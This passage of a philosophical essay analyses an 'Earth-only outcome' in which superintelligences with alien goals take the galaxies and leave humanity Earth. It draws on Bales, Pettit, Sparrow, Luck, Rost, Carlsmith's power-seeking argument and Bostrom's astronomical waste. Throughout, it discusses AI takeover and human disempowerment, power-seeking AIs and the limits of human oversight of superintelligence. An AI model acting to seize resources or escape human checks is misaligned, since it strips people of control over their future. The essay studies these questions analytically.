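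The plan gives everybody tickets to space resources. A commenter on *AI 2040* puts the expected value of one person's allotment at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or 0.4 of a galaxy if the reachable universe contains four billion galaxies. People may then sell their claims. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. It also mentions releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically. Guardian AIs on the probes could enforce the claims.

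Giving people tradable tickets to galaxies combines two theories of property. The first allocation resembles equal shares, and after that Nozick's rule about voluntary sales applies. The Earth-only outcome is different because the superintelligences have alien goals and haven't consulted anyone. Tickets would protect people there only if the AIs recognised them as property before taking the galaxies. On the first-occupancy theory, a ticket to a galaxy that nobody has visited is no more valid than Balboa's declaration, but on the equal-shares theory it records a claim that its holder already had. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post from 2026, ridicules the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence. They do survive on Earth in the Earth-only outcome, but this does not make a ticket to a galaxy valid.

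One published objection is that tradable tickets would make inequality permanent. The critic, who would welcome the plan's future overall, argues that rich people would buy up galaxies with assets on Earth, so people's wealth when powerful AI arrived would determine who controls space forever. The critic compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few buyers in control within a decade. The supplement itself warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position. The critic argues that a final division based on wealth would have the same effect, because people would take reckless risks and resist safety measures that might delay their gains.

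The critic also makes an argument about lifespans. Bigger houses soon stop making people happier, but more energy might keep extending a person's life, so someone with one galaxy would live a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. The numbers are so large that this argument is hard to assess. A human body uses about 100 watts. The Milky Way's starlight over ten billion years, if someone could store it, would power one body for about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years. Many people would not consider it unjust to live only that long. The objection is stronger for someone who wants to support a large population of descendants, since more galaxies can support more people.

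The lower the price of a ticket, the more concentrated ownership could become. The commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. World assets are about $500 trillion, or roughly $60,000 per person. If everybody asked $60,000 for a ticket, a buyer with 1% of all assets could buy one ticket in a hundred. If everybody asked $600, the same buyer could own the entire reachable universe. The Russian precedent suggests the lower price, because people who needed cash were selling something of uncertain value. But Astral Codex Ten describes a citizens' dividend in the plan that rises to $1.6 million per person a year by 2035, and people that rich would have little reason to sell quickly.

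The worry would be greater if AIs could buy tickets too. A reader of Salib and Goldstein asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Such AIs could buy tickets by offering cures for diseases, just as they could buy farms on Earth. Humanity could then start out owning every galaxy and end up with only Earth, even if nobody violated anyone's rights.

The critic proposes banning ticket sales, including indirect sales through long leases or collateral, and compares this with laws against selling organs or pension rights. The ban would block some trades both sides want, but would also stop superintelligences from talking people out of their shares.

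The critic also proposes allocating only the region within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a later contest or civic process. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, so most of the endowment would remain open to later generations. But the outer shells would belong to no one until somebody allocated them, and a superintelligence that accepted first occupancy could take them without breaking its ban.

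## Whether humanity would be disempowered

People in the Earth-only outcome would have no say in how anyone uses the galaxies, whoever has the best claim to them, but that doesn't settle whether humanity would be disempowered. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that arguments about AI takeover mostly address why AIs would gain enormous power, and much less why humans would lose any. One person can gain power without taking it from others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients can do more with their lives too. But power over another person requires that person to be subject to it.

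Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment:

- Domination is illegitimate power over others. Power over someone is the ability to get her to do things she otherwise wouldn't, and it can be legitimate. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent to this and benefit from it.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships.
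- Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world ruled by one human tyrant would not count, because a human would still be shaping it.

Bales assumes for most of his paper that AIs will not respect human flourishing. He mentions that training might give them deontological restrictions such as the ban, but he sets this aside, so his conclusions may not hold in the Earth-only outcome.

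### Life on Earth

Bales thinks incapacitation is most likely if AIs have goals that can always use more resources. Such AIs might take whatever people need to live. The ban rules this out because it protects people's bodies, homes and farms. Most people would be at least as able to build a good life as they are now.

People who own nothing are an exception. Suppose AIs offer to do any job for the price of a loaf of bread a day. A farmer who owns land can hire them and get rich, but a labourer with only her work to sell can no longer earn a living. The AIs have violated none of her rights and owe her no help. Her government could still tax the farmer to support her, because the ban applies only to AIs. Whether she could build a good life would then depend on whether people still ran the government.

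Humanity might be disempowered even if superintelligences respect human rights. Some AI safety researchers warn of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers, and they will need them less as AIs take over these roles. If a government gets nine tenths of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it would lose at most a tenth if every human worker went on strike. Officials may also hand decisions to AIs because the AIs decide better, and voters may ask AIs how to vote. All of this can happen by consent, so a ban on violating human rights would not stop it.

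The ban would remove one pressure towards this result. A country that kept people in charge might become poorer than its neighbours, but it would not have to fear conquest by AI armies, since no superintelligence could take part in an unjust attack. Whether people stayed in charge of Earth would depend largely on whether they cared enough to give up some wealth for it.

Humans would clearly be disenfranchised beyond Earth. Bales describes nearly the same situation, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-scale civilisation, leaving humanity with no say in most of what civilisation does. Some people might deny that this is disempowerment, since humans could still flourish. Bales replies that the choice of word is hard to separate from a judgement about how bad the situation is. One consideration he mentions is whether the AIs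 would build something morally desirable, which their alien goals make doubtful. Whether the loss would be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe is a question about value.

### A master who never interferes

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines freedom as the absence of domination. This follows a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic, where a slave counted as unfree however much her master let her do. An agent dominates someone if it can interfere in her choices more or less at will. Interfering means removing one of her options, attaching a penalty to it, misleading her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions may still let her say what she likes at election time. Pettit holds that the worker has latitude but lacks liberty, because she speaks only with her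 employer's permission.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that people would be unfree under any superintelligence, however friendly.

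Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. This would be an improvement, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the powerful are "hostage to reason". They must justify their actions in terms that people accept, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow adds that people would have reason to flatter the AI, much as pets work to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

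The superintelligences in the Earth-only outcome could also take over Earth if nothing held them back. Bales accepts that such cases fairly clearly involve domination if the mere ability to control people is enough. He concentrates on whether AIs would exercise that control, and by that test the Earth-only outcome looks much better. AIs would want to control people to use their labour or to prevent them from becoming a threat. Very weak AIs could not control people, and very strong ones would have little reason to, so Bales suggests there may be a "Goldilocks zone" in between where the danger is greatest. Superintelligences that could turn whole planets into solar collectors would be far beyond that zone, and the ban would forbid them to use force anyway.

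Some philosophers deny that an unused power takes away anybody's freedom. Moen associates this rival view with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others. They hold that a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. On this view, people would be as free on Earth as before, but they would lose the freedom to settle Andromeda, because the AIs living there would keep them out.

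On Pettit's theory, that loss matters less than one might expect. Domination matters most when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in her society and that everyone can have at the same time. His examples include associating with others, moving house and getting access to material resources. Settling another galaxy is not a basic liberty today. But Pettit allows these liberties to change with technology, so it could become one for people who lived for millions of years.

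The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects instead to subordination, in which one person ranks below another in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit, the stronger party can presumably end subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, but domination lasts as long as the power does. Kolodny also limits subordination to people who have real relationships with one another. Superintelligences that left Earth alone would therefore dominate people on Pettit's account but not subordinate them on Kolodny's. This helps explain why opinions about the Earth-only outcome differ so much, since it has the inequality of power found in slavery but almost none of the daily humiliation.

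### The comparison with God

Luck (2024) suggests in *Freedom, AI and God* that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that God does not exist. Luck takes God to be, at minimum, a being who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could resist or overthrow it, even if it listened to people's wishes. Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate people therefore all apply to God as well.

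Many believers will not accept that conclusion, and Luck thinks they should reject the assumption that people ought to want complete freedom. He imagines a friendly superintelligence helping humanity to develop technologies that slowly corrupt people. They come to fear for their luxuries and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They succeed unless the AI can act against human interests and stop them. Luck considers the future in which it stops them better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He also points to parents, who dominate their children and could not care for them properly otherwise. Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving someone able to interfere for the right reasons.

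A believer might accept domination by God because God is good, but Luck doesn't claim that a superintelligence would be good, and he is not confident that even a friendly one would be the right kind of agent. *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls the idea of a super-AI that rightly dominates people highly problematic if people understand how it works, and even more so if they don't.

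Luck's defence fits the superintelligences in the Earth-only outcome much less well than the friendly AI that Luck describes. They have alien goals, and the ban does not make them wise about when to interfere. The defence would cover them only if the ban could play the role that goodness plays in God's case.

### Goodwill and constraints

Sparrow argues that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. But he also says that people would remain free if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. His argument therefore depends on the difference between an AI that merely never wants to harm people and one that cannot want to. He doubts that a system with such fixed limits on its desires would be a real agent, and that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence.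 He also warns that the AI's fixed idea of human interests might be wrong.

Luck answers the doubt about agency with the example of a decent person, who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. Nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent. The ban restricts an AI even less, because it limits what the AI does and not what it wants.

Suppose a superintelligence accepts the ban and cannot abandon it. People would then not depend on its goodwill the way workers depend on the mood of a kind employer, who could become unkind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests a comparison with physics, noting that physical laws determine what people's bodies do in every detail but do not coerce anyone. If no one, including the superintelligence, could change the ban, living under it would be more like living with gravity than living with a master.

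The comparison works only for acts that the ban clearly covers. Luck quotes an account on which power is arbitrary unless reliable rules give the person affected some control over how others use it. An unbreakable ban is reliable, but it gives people no control. Where the wording leaves something open, the superintelligence sets its own limits, such as how much it may heat the planet or how large a risk it may impose on everyone. Within those limits, it can interfere at will. Even with a permanent ban, people would therefore remain dominated in matters that the ban doesn't clearly cover.

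People would also find it very hard to verify that an AI couldn't abandon the ban. On Pettit's theory, this would affect their peace of mind more than their freedom. He holds that someone can be dominated without ever finding out, and that a free person can be fearful without good reason. But without verification, people would have to plan as if the ban might fail.

Bales raises the possibility that AIs could build institutions to limit their own members' power over humans, or to make that power legitimate. He thinks this might happen if some AIs respect human flourishing and others do not. The effect on freedom would depend on who controls the institutions:

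| What keeps a superintelligence from harming people | Could it change its mind? | Could people challenge its decisions? | Does it dominate people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rule that it can revise | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rule that it cannot abandon | No | No | Only where the rule leaves it a choice |
| Other AIs that enforce the rule | Yes, but they would stop it | No | No, but the enforcers might |
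| Courts that AIs obey and people can use | Yes, but the courts would stop it | Yes | No, as far as the courts' power extends |

The problem in the fourth row also exists among humans. A large enough group of citizens could always overrun the police and courts that protect a single person. Critics of Pettit argue that if the mere possibility of such an alliance makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. A defender can say that these alliances are hard to form, since their members would have to find one another, agree and trust each other. Pettit does not require absolute security, and he accepts that social norms and the fear of being shunned can sometimes be enough. But human citizens share a society with the people they might attack, and many would refuse to join in, whereas superintelligences could coordinate in seconds and would have no humans in their group.

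The arrangement in the last row would demand a lot from people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests a superintelligence that holds a limited public office against six conditions, including whether it is accountable and whether it can be corrected. The superintelligence fails four. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, for example by stopping the office from expanding. He does not think they could fix domination, because citizens can only contest a decision if they can tell that it is arbitrary, and a much cleverer official can make this impossible to judge. He also finds that different checks start to fail together because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee the AI.

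Rost's official governs people, whereas the superintelligences in the Earth-only outcome need not govern anyone. A woman whose house an AI has seized would know it without help, and she could take the case to court. But she would need help, probably from another superintelligence, to know whether a persuasive offer had cheated her or whether a factory on Mercury had put her at risk.

Weapons might give people a cruder check on AIs. Bales imagines humans having weapons so destructive, and so well protected from a first strike, that AIs would not think Earth worth the risk. People would then depend less on the AIs' rules, but only until the AIs found a defence. An AI could build that defence without breaking the ban or violating anyone's rights.

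### A ceiling on growth

People under domination have often escaped it by becoming stronger. Colonies became independent, and workers formed unions. In the Earth-only outcome, humans would probably never escape this way, because the limit on their power would be physical.

Within that limit, people could live extremely well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humans with factory-farmed animals, which suffer because farmers benefit from the process that hurts them. Superintelligences would have no use for humans, so they would have no such reason to make them suffer. If the AIs chose to provide good conditions, the systems needed would use only a small part of humanity's own share of resources. The ban does not require the AIs to provide these conditions, but people who kept Earth's energy and could hire or build capable AIs could provide much of this for themselves.

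But humans could not grow to match the superintelligences. A given amount of matter can perform only a certain amount of computation, and a mind spread across several stars has to wait years for its parts to exchange signals. If people shared Earth's sunlight equally and left none for plants, each of them would have about 20 million watts, enough to power a million human brains at 20 watts each. That would allow a lot of growth, but a single superintelligence that collected all the light of a star like the Sun would still have about two billion times as much power as all of humanity.

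Other fuels would not help much. People could burn hydrogen from the oceans in fusion reactors, but the waste heat would make Earth unlivable long before they caught up. Earth also has only about one 330,000th of the Sun's mass to build computers from. Once the stars have burned out, a civilisation will have to live on whatever it has stored. According to the post, a tiny share of the universe's resources would then limit how long people and civilisations could last, and might force them to shrink.

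The ceiling makes the other kinds of disempowerment permanent. People could check the superintelligences by force only if they were about as powerful, and becoming that powerful would take resources the superintelligences already owned. The AIs might sell or give them a few thousand stars, a tiny loss to AIs with billions of galaxies, but they could also refuse. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the real opportunity to get a larger share will probably come earlier, during the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

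### Influence most people never had

Most individuals have never had any influence over the course of civilisation, so it is fair to ask what they would lose. If a typical worker quits, her employer hires someone similar. Her purchases don't change prices, and her vote almost never decides an election. Engineers she has never met invent the technology that changes her job, without consulting her. Her children may reject her values. Even so, she may be happy, because she cares most about her family, friends and work. If AI officials replaced the human officials who now ignore her, she might notice only that her taxes were easier to file.

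European aristocrats lost most of their political power over the last few centuries, but their descendants gained antibiotics and central heating, and few of them would want to go back. Disempowerment may therefore do little harm to most people's welfare, and arguments that treat it as an obvious disaster for each person are exaggerated.

But many tiny shares of influence can add up to a lot. In a country of ten million voters, a single vote hardly ever decides anything, yet if elections were abolished, the citizens would together lose control of the government. Humanity would likewise lose control of its future, even if each person has almost no influence over it. People with no influence as individuals have also often gained it together. Women won the vote and workers won shorter hours by organising, which succeeded partly because others needed their cooperation, but superintelligences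 would not need humanity's.

Humanity could still learn to steer its future collectively, even if, as a sceptic could object, it largely hasn't done so yet. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and people's values today would shock their ancestors from three centuries ago. But international agreements have banned most uses of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, for example. The Earth-only outcome would end the possibility of humanity learning to steer what happens beyond Earth.

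Rost draws on the principle that communities should govern themselves in matters that primarily affect them, even when a higher authority would be more efficient. This clearly favours human control of Earth, and it also supports a human say in what happens to the Sun and to anything that might collide with Earth. It gives people on Earth little claim to decide what happens in Andromeda, whose light takes 2.5 million years to reach them. They would need another basis for that claim, such as a right to an equal share of unowned resources or the prospect of their descendants living there.

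How much power humans would lose by keeping only Earth also depends on what they would have done without superintelligence, because disenfranchisement involves losing influence they would otherwise have had. If they would never have left the solar system, they lose no influence over distant galaxies when AIs settle those galaxies. If they would have settled them within a few thousand years, they lose nearly all the influence humanity would ever have had.

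### Giving up the stars

People might choose not to settle the galaxies, either to leave them wild or because they think AIs would use them better. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant defends handing control to AIs, but only if people first make AIs that are smart, reflective and virtuous. Another objects that a few conspirators might still manipulate such AIs. If humanity made this decision after proper debate, it would have used its influence and consented to the galaxies serving other ends. In the Earth-only outcome, the superintelligences take the galaxies first, without asking humanity.

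Some humans made a decision in that case too, by building the superintelligences. But a few companies and governments could have done so without consulting anyone else. Humanity would not have made that choice, just as a sailor's decision to open a valve is not a decision by everyone on the ship.

If humanity had a real choice, it would not have to choose quickly, since waiting a thousand years would put less than one in a million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could use that time to build superintelligence safely and then keep far more than a sliver of the universe. It answers the usual objection, that some other catastrophe might destroy humanity first, by arguing that nearly all the serious risks over a thousand years would be human-made, and that a civilisation able to enforce a worldwide pause on superintelligence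 could probably control those as well. This is a good reply to people who care mainly about the long-term future, but it offers little to a seventy-year-old who hopes that a superintelligence will cure ageing.

Choosing to give up the galaxies would also not solve everything for later generations. Somebody born in 2600 would find the galaxies gone whether her ancestors had given them away or AIs had taken them. Her ancestors could have left her some choice by lending the galaxies or releasing them a few at a time, but otherwise their consent would not help her.

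Bales suggests judging such a future differently before and after it becomes settled. If AIs have moral status and greatly outnumber humans, a society in which they have most of the influence might be just once it exists, but people still deciding whether to create those AIs need not consider it desirable.

Consent does more to remove disenfranchisement than to remove domination. People who freely give away the galaxies need not be anybody's subjects, but people who freely accept a master still have one. Sparrow allows that humans might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they should see this as a threat even then. The basketball players in Bales's example can safely agree to their coach's authority because they can leave the team, whereas nobody on Earth could leave a universe that belonged to superintelligences.

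## How much value would be lost

Bales leaves open whether losing all say over the galaxies would be an existential catastrophe, since that depends on how good the future there could have been. The best-known attempt to quantify this is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper on how much value is lost by delaying space settlement.

### Bostrom's count of unlived lives

Bostrom counts unused starlight as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could have used the energy to support people with good lives. To get a lower bound, he considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way:

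1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
4. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ human minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
5. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

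A century has about three billion seconds, so this comes to 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He sets aside a larger estimate, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate that doesn't assume computers could run human minds. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could support 10²³ of them, and each second of delay in colonizing it would lose over ten trillion potential lives.

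Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think lives today are worth living. He also assumes that a person's happiness doesn't count for less because many other people are happy, or because it comes later. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, usually accept both of these last two assumptions. But Bostrom points out that somebody who cares about friendship, character or beauty can reach the same conclusion, as long as a significant part of what she values counts equally regardless of when it exists or how much of it there already is.

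Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources lasted a billion years, cutting the risk of losing them all by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

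In the Earth-only outcome, the loss is permanent. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, the phrase now mostly refers to this kind of loss, from settlement that fails or goes wrong, rather than to loss from delay. Applying Bostrom's cautious figure to all 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars gives 4 × 10³⁰ people alive at any one time, compared with perhaps ten billion on Earth. Bostrom stopped at the supercluster because other civilisations are more likely to have settled more distant regions first. Even the supercluster would hold ten trillion times as many people as Earth.

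### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Neither definition requires anyone to die. If humanity could have settled billions of galaxies but can now never have more than one planet, both definitions seem to apply.

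The definitions of existential catastrophe apply less neatly if superintelligences belong to the group whose potential matters. Bostrom refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AIs if they count as life. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. A superintelligence that accepts and obeys a ban on violating rights looks somewhat like a moral agent. If it is one, then humanity in Ord's sense has gained the galaxies, and there has been a catastrophe only if the superintelligences waste them.

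Ord also leaves open how to measure potential. One option is the value of the best future still possible. By that measure, the Earth-only outcome might involve no loss, because the superintelligences could decide to do something wonderful with the galaxies, however unlikely this is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this to his own ability to jump out of a window, which he won't do. Another option is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. By that measure, people confined to Earth would have lost nearly everything, because no policy of theirs would get the galaxies back.

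Defining a catastrophe as a fall in the expected value of the future causes a different problem. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the discovery would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves these difficulties unresolved and more loosely defines a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Since superintelligences with stable alien goals would not realistically change them, the Earth-only outcome meets this definition if those goals are worth little.

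Carlsmith's report examines a six-premise argument that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2070. The first five premises are that companies become able to build AI systems that plan and understand power, that they have strong incentives to build them, that safe systems are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, and that this power-seeking grows until almost all humans are permanently disempowered. The sixth is that this unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it a probability of 95% if the other five are true, the highest of the six. He multiplied the six probabilities to get about 5% in 2021, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

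Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth premise, and he has several doubts about it. Less value would be lost through disempowerment if AIs tended to make something good of the future. They might do so if intelligent systems came to share the same goals, but Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't expect them to adopt a goal because it is right. An AI programmed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He finds it harder to judge whether the advantages of cooperation might lead AIs to share goals, though he thinks it unwise to rely on this when AIs are much stronger than people. The AIs might also be conscious and happy, get what they want, or share some human values. Carlsmith objects only to disempowerment that AIs force on people. He thinks that sharing power with them may eventually be right if humanity chooses it with full knowledge.

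Superintelligences behave much better in the Earth-only outcome than in Carlsmith's argument. Humans would also keep power over Earth, so his premise covers this outcome only if losing all influence elsewhere counts as disempowerment. But the ban improves only how AIs treat people. Their goals, which are alien by assumption, would still determine what they do with the galaxies, where nearly all the resources are. Their good behaviour on Earth therefore gives little reason to lower his 95%.

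### How value grows with resources

Take the sunlight that reaches Earth as one unit of resources. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion units, so 4 × 10²⁰ stars like it would give off about 9 × 10²⁹. (Ord's starlight figures give about 2 × 10²⁹, which would barely change what follows.) Let v(x) be the value of people putting x units to good use. Suppose for now that alien goals are worth nothing and that humans would have used everything well. If people keep only Earth's sunlight, the share of value that remains is v(1) divided by v(9 × 10²⁹).

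| Value of x units | Share that Earth keeps | With a different unit or constant |
|---|---|---|
| v = x | About 10⁻³⁰ | The same |
| v = ln(1 + x) | 1% | 25% if the unit is one person's share of Earth's sunlight; 10⁻¹¹ if it is the Sun's output |
| v = x/(x + 0.01) | 99% | 50% if the constant is 1; under a billionth if it is the Sun's output |

The linear formula, v = x, expresses the view that a good life adds the same value however many others there are, so a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. Total utilitarians hold this view, and for them the Earth-only outcome is almost exactly as bad as extinction.

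With the logarithmic formula, v = ln(1 + x), every doubling of 1 + x adds the same value. Going from nothing to one unit is one doubling, and going from nothing to the whole endowment is about a hundred, so Earth provides about 1%. Economists often use a logarithm to describe how income benefits one person, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to somebody who is rich. A logarithm is less convincing for counting people, because it implies that a child's happiness matters less when trillions of children in other galaxies are happy.

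The formula v = x/(x + 0.01) gives a value of 0.5 when x is 0.01, a hundredth of Earth's sunlight, and approaches 1 as x grows. It suits someone who thinks what matters is having a flourishing civilisation, with science, art and many ways of living, and that more of the same adds little. She would think very well of a future in which humans keep only Earth. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* defines a "Strong Utopia" as a future that achieves at least 95% of its potential value, and on this formula an Earth where people live well would qualify.

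But the 1% and the 99% depend on the choice of unit and constant. The logarithm gives a different answer in each unit for x, because the 1 added to x stands for a different amount each time. In the levelling-off formula, Earth alone provides roughly 1/(1 + k) of the value, where k is the constant. Setting k at 0.01 assumes that value levels off well before a civilisation uses a whole planet, so relying on the 99% requires a reason why value doesn't level off at the scale of a galaxy instead. One possible reason is that everything people now care about fits on Earth. That is some evidence, but people have only ever formed their values while living on one planet.

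William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer a way to test such judgements in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

By this test, somebody who puts the Earth-only outcome at 1% must prefer a gamble with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction. Few people would agree to that, even though the logarithm sounds like a moderate compromise. On the linear view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best future would be enough. Somebody who puts the outcome at 99% would refuse any gamble with more than a 1% risk of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a person can think a gamble has a higher value and still consider it wrong to impose it on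 others.

They also argue against the idea that value levels off so early. The universe probably extends far beyond the part people can reach and contains many other civilisations. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, the total would already be huge, and everything humanity could add would be a tiny step along the curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the linear result applies again, and keeping only Earth would preserve about 10⁻³⁰ of the achievable value.

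The 99% figure holds only if value levels off as the difference humanity makes grows, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Such a view can prefer one option even when another stochastically dominates it in total value. This violates the principle Tarsney used to set a threshold for risk.

A view of this kind also has to combine good and bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more natural to add them up separately, so that happiness in one place doesn't cancel misery in another. But if one happy solar system achieves half of all possible value, and a miserable one counts as much against a future as a happy one counts for it, then a single miserable solar system among 10²² stars would limit an otherwise perfect future to half at most. The ban in the Earth-only outcome doesn't protect the minds that AIs create, so one star's worth of suffering AIs could reduce an outcome that this view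 had rated at 99% to half or less.

Adding up all the good and bad first, and letting only the total level off, avoids this difficulty but causes another. A universe with a million galaxies of misery and enough happy galaxies to balance them exactly would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it nearly the best possible.

### People who would never exist

Bostrom's figures represent a loss only if it is bad that happy people never come to exist. The main theories of population ethics, which compare populations of different sizes, differ on this. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth with a well-being of 80 each, where 0 is a life barely worth living. A human civilisation spread across the galaxies would have added 4 × 10³⁰ people with a well-being of 40 each.

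| View | How it values a population | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Adds up everyone's well-being | Settled galaxies, by a factor of 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Critical level of 20 | Adds up the amounts by which lives exceed or fall short of 20 | Settled galaxies, by a factor of about 10²⁰ |
| Critical level of 50 | Does the same with 50 | Earth only, since the settled galaxies are worse than nothing |
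| Average | Takes average well-being | Earth only, with 80 against 40 |
| Person-affecting | Asks whether anybody who exists anyway is better or worse off | Neither, if the settlers don't affect life on Earth |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe variable-value views, which combine the total and average views. Common versions are close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for enormous ones.

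The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that settlers would be worse off than people on Earth. If settlers also had a well-being of 80, the loss would be astronomical on both critical-level views, and the outcomes would tie on the average view. A civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably give its members lives at least as good as those on Earth, so the two critical-level rows are likely to agree in practice.

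Each view has an implication that is hard to accept. The total view implies that for any number of people with wonderful lives, a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would be better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid this but imply that adding people who are glad to be alive can make the world worse. The average view implies that if everybody were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would make the world better.

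The person-affecting view is the best argument available for thinking that the Earth-only outcome loses nothing. The non-identity problem could be grounds for dismissing the settlers' claim to the galaxies. It would then also be grounds for dismissing the loss of 4 × 10³⁰ lives at a time, because nobody is worse off for never existing. Bostrom reasons the same way in a footnote.

But the same reasoning would also excuse burying a bomb set to explode in two hundred years. On a strict person-affecting view, it would not matter if everyone born after the present generation led a short, painful life that was barely worth living.

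A defender could again say that we should protect whoever is alive at the time, without saying that there should be more people. They could then condemn the bomb and the painful lives without objecting to empty galaxies. This is a reasonable position that many people would accept. But it implies that a galaxy full of happy people is no better than an empty one, while a galaxy full of miserable people is presumably worse, so the defender has to explain why only misery counts.

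On person-affecting views, losing the galaxies can still be a loss if people now alive could have used them. Bostrom also considers the case where nobody now alive will live long enough to do so. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive when he was writing. That would be a terrible loss, comparable in scale to poverty and disease, but nobody would suffer it in the Earth-only outcome.

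In the other case, medicine halts ageing and some people alive today survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom argues that forecasts are too unreliable to give this a probability below, say, 1%. Even a 1% chance of an astronomical benefit could be astronomically valuable.

The size of the benefit would depend on what one person could do with a galaxy. Like the critic of tradable tickets, Bostrom thinks resources might keep extending a life long after they stop making it more comfortable, and he adds that they might also expand a person's mental powers. If the endowment were divided equally, each living person would have roughly 10³⁰ times as much power as she would from an equal share of Earth's sunlight. If her well-being grew in proportion to that power, she would lose nearly everything she could have had, as the world does on the linear view, but if a few thousand good years would satisfy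 her, she would lose almost nothing.

A person's loss also depends on the alternative. Bostrom points out that somebody who cares about people now alive must weigh a species-wide disaster against the certainty that people will die of old age before superintelligence is built. Somebody already old would get no galaxy from a careful civilisation that took two centuries to build it. She might do better in the Earth-only outcome if the superintelligences sold her a cure for ageing.

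### What alien goals are worth

So far, we have assumed that the galaxies produce no value once AIs take them. On the linear view, this assumption matters far more than anything that happens on Earth. Let q be the value AIs produce with the galaxies, as a fraction of what good use would produce. If q is above about 10⁻³⁰, the galaxies produce more value than Earth does, even if everybody on Earth is perfectly happy.

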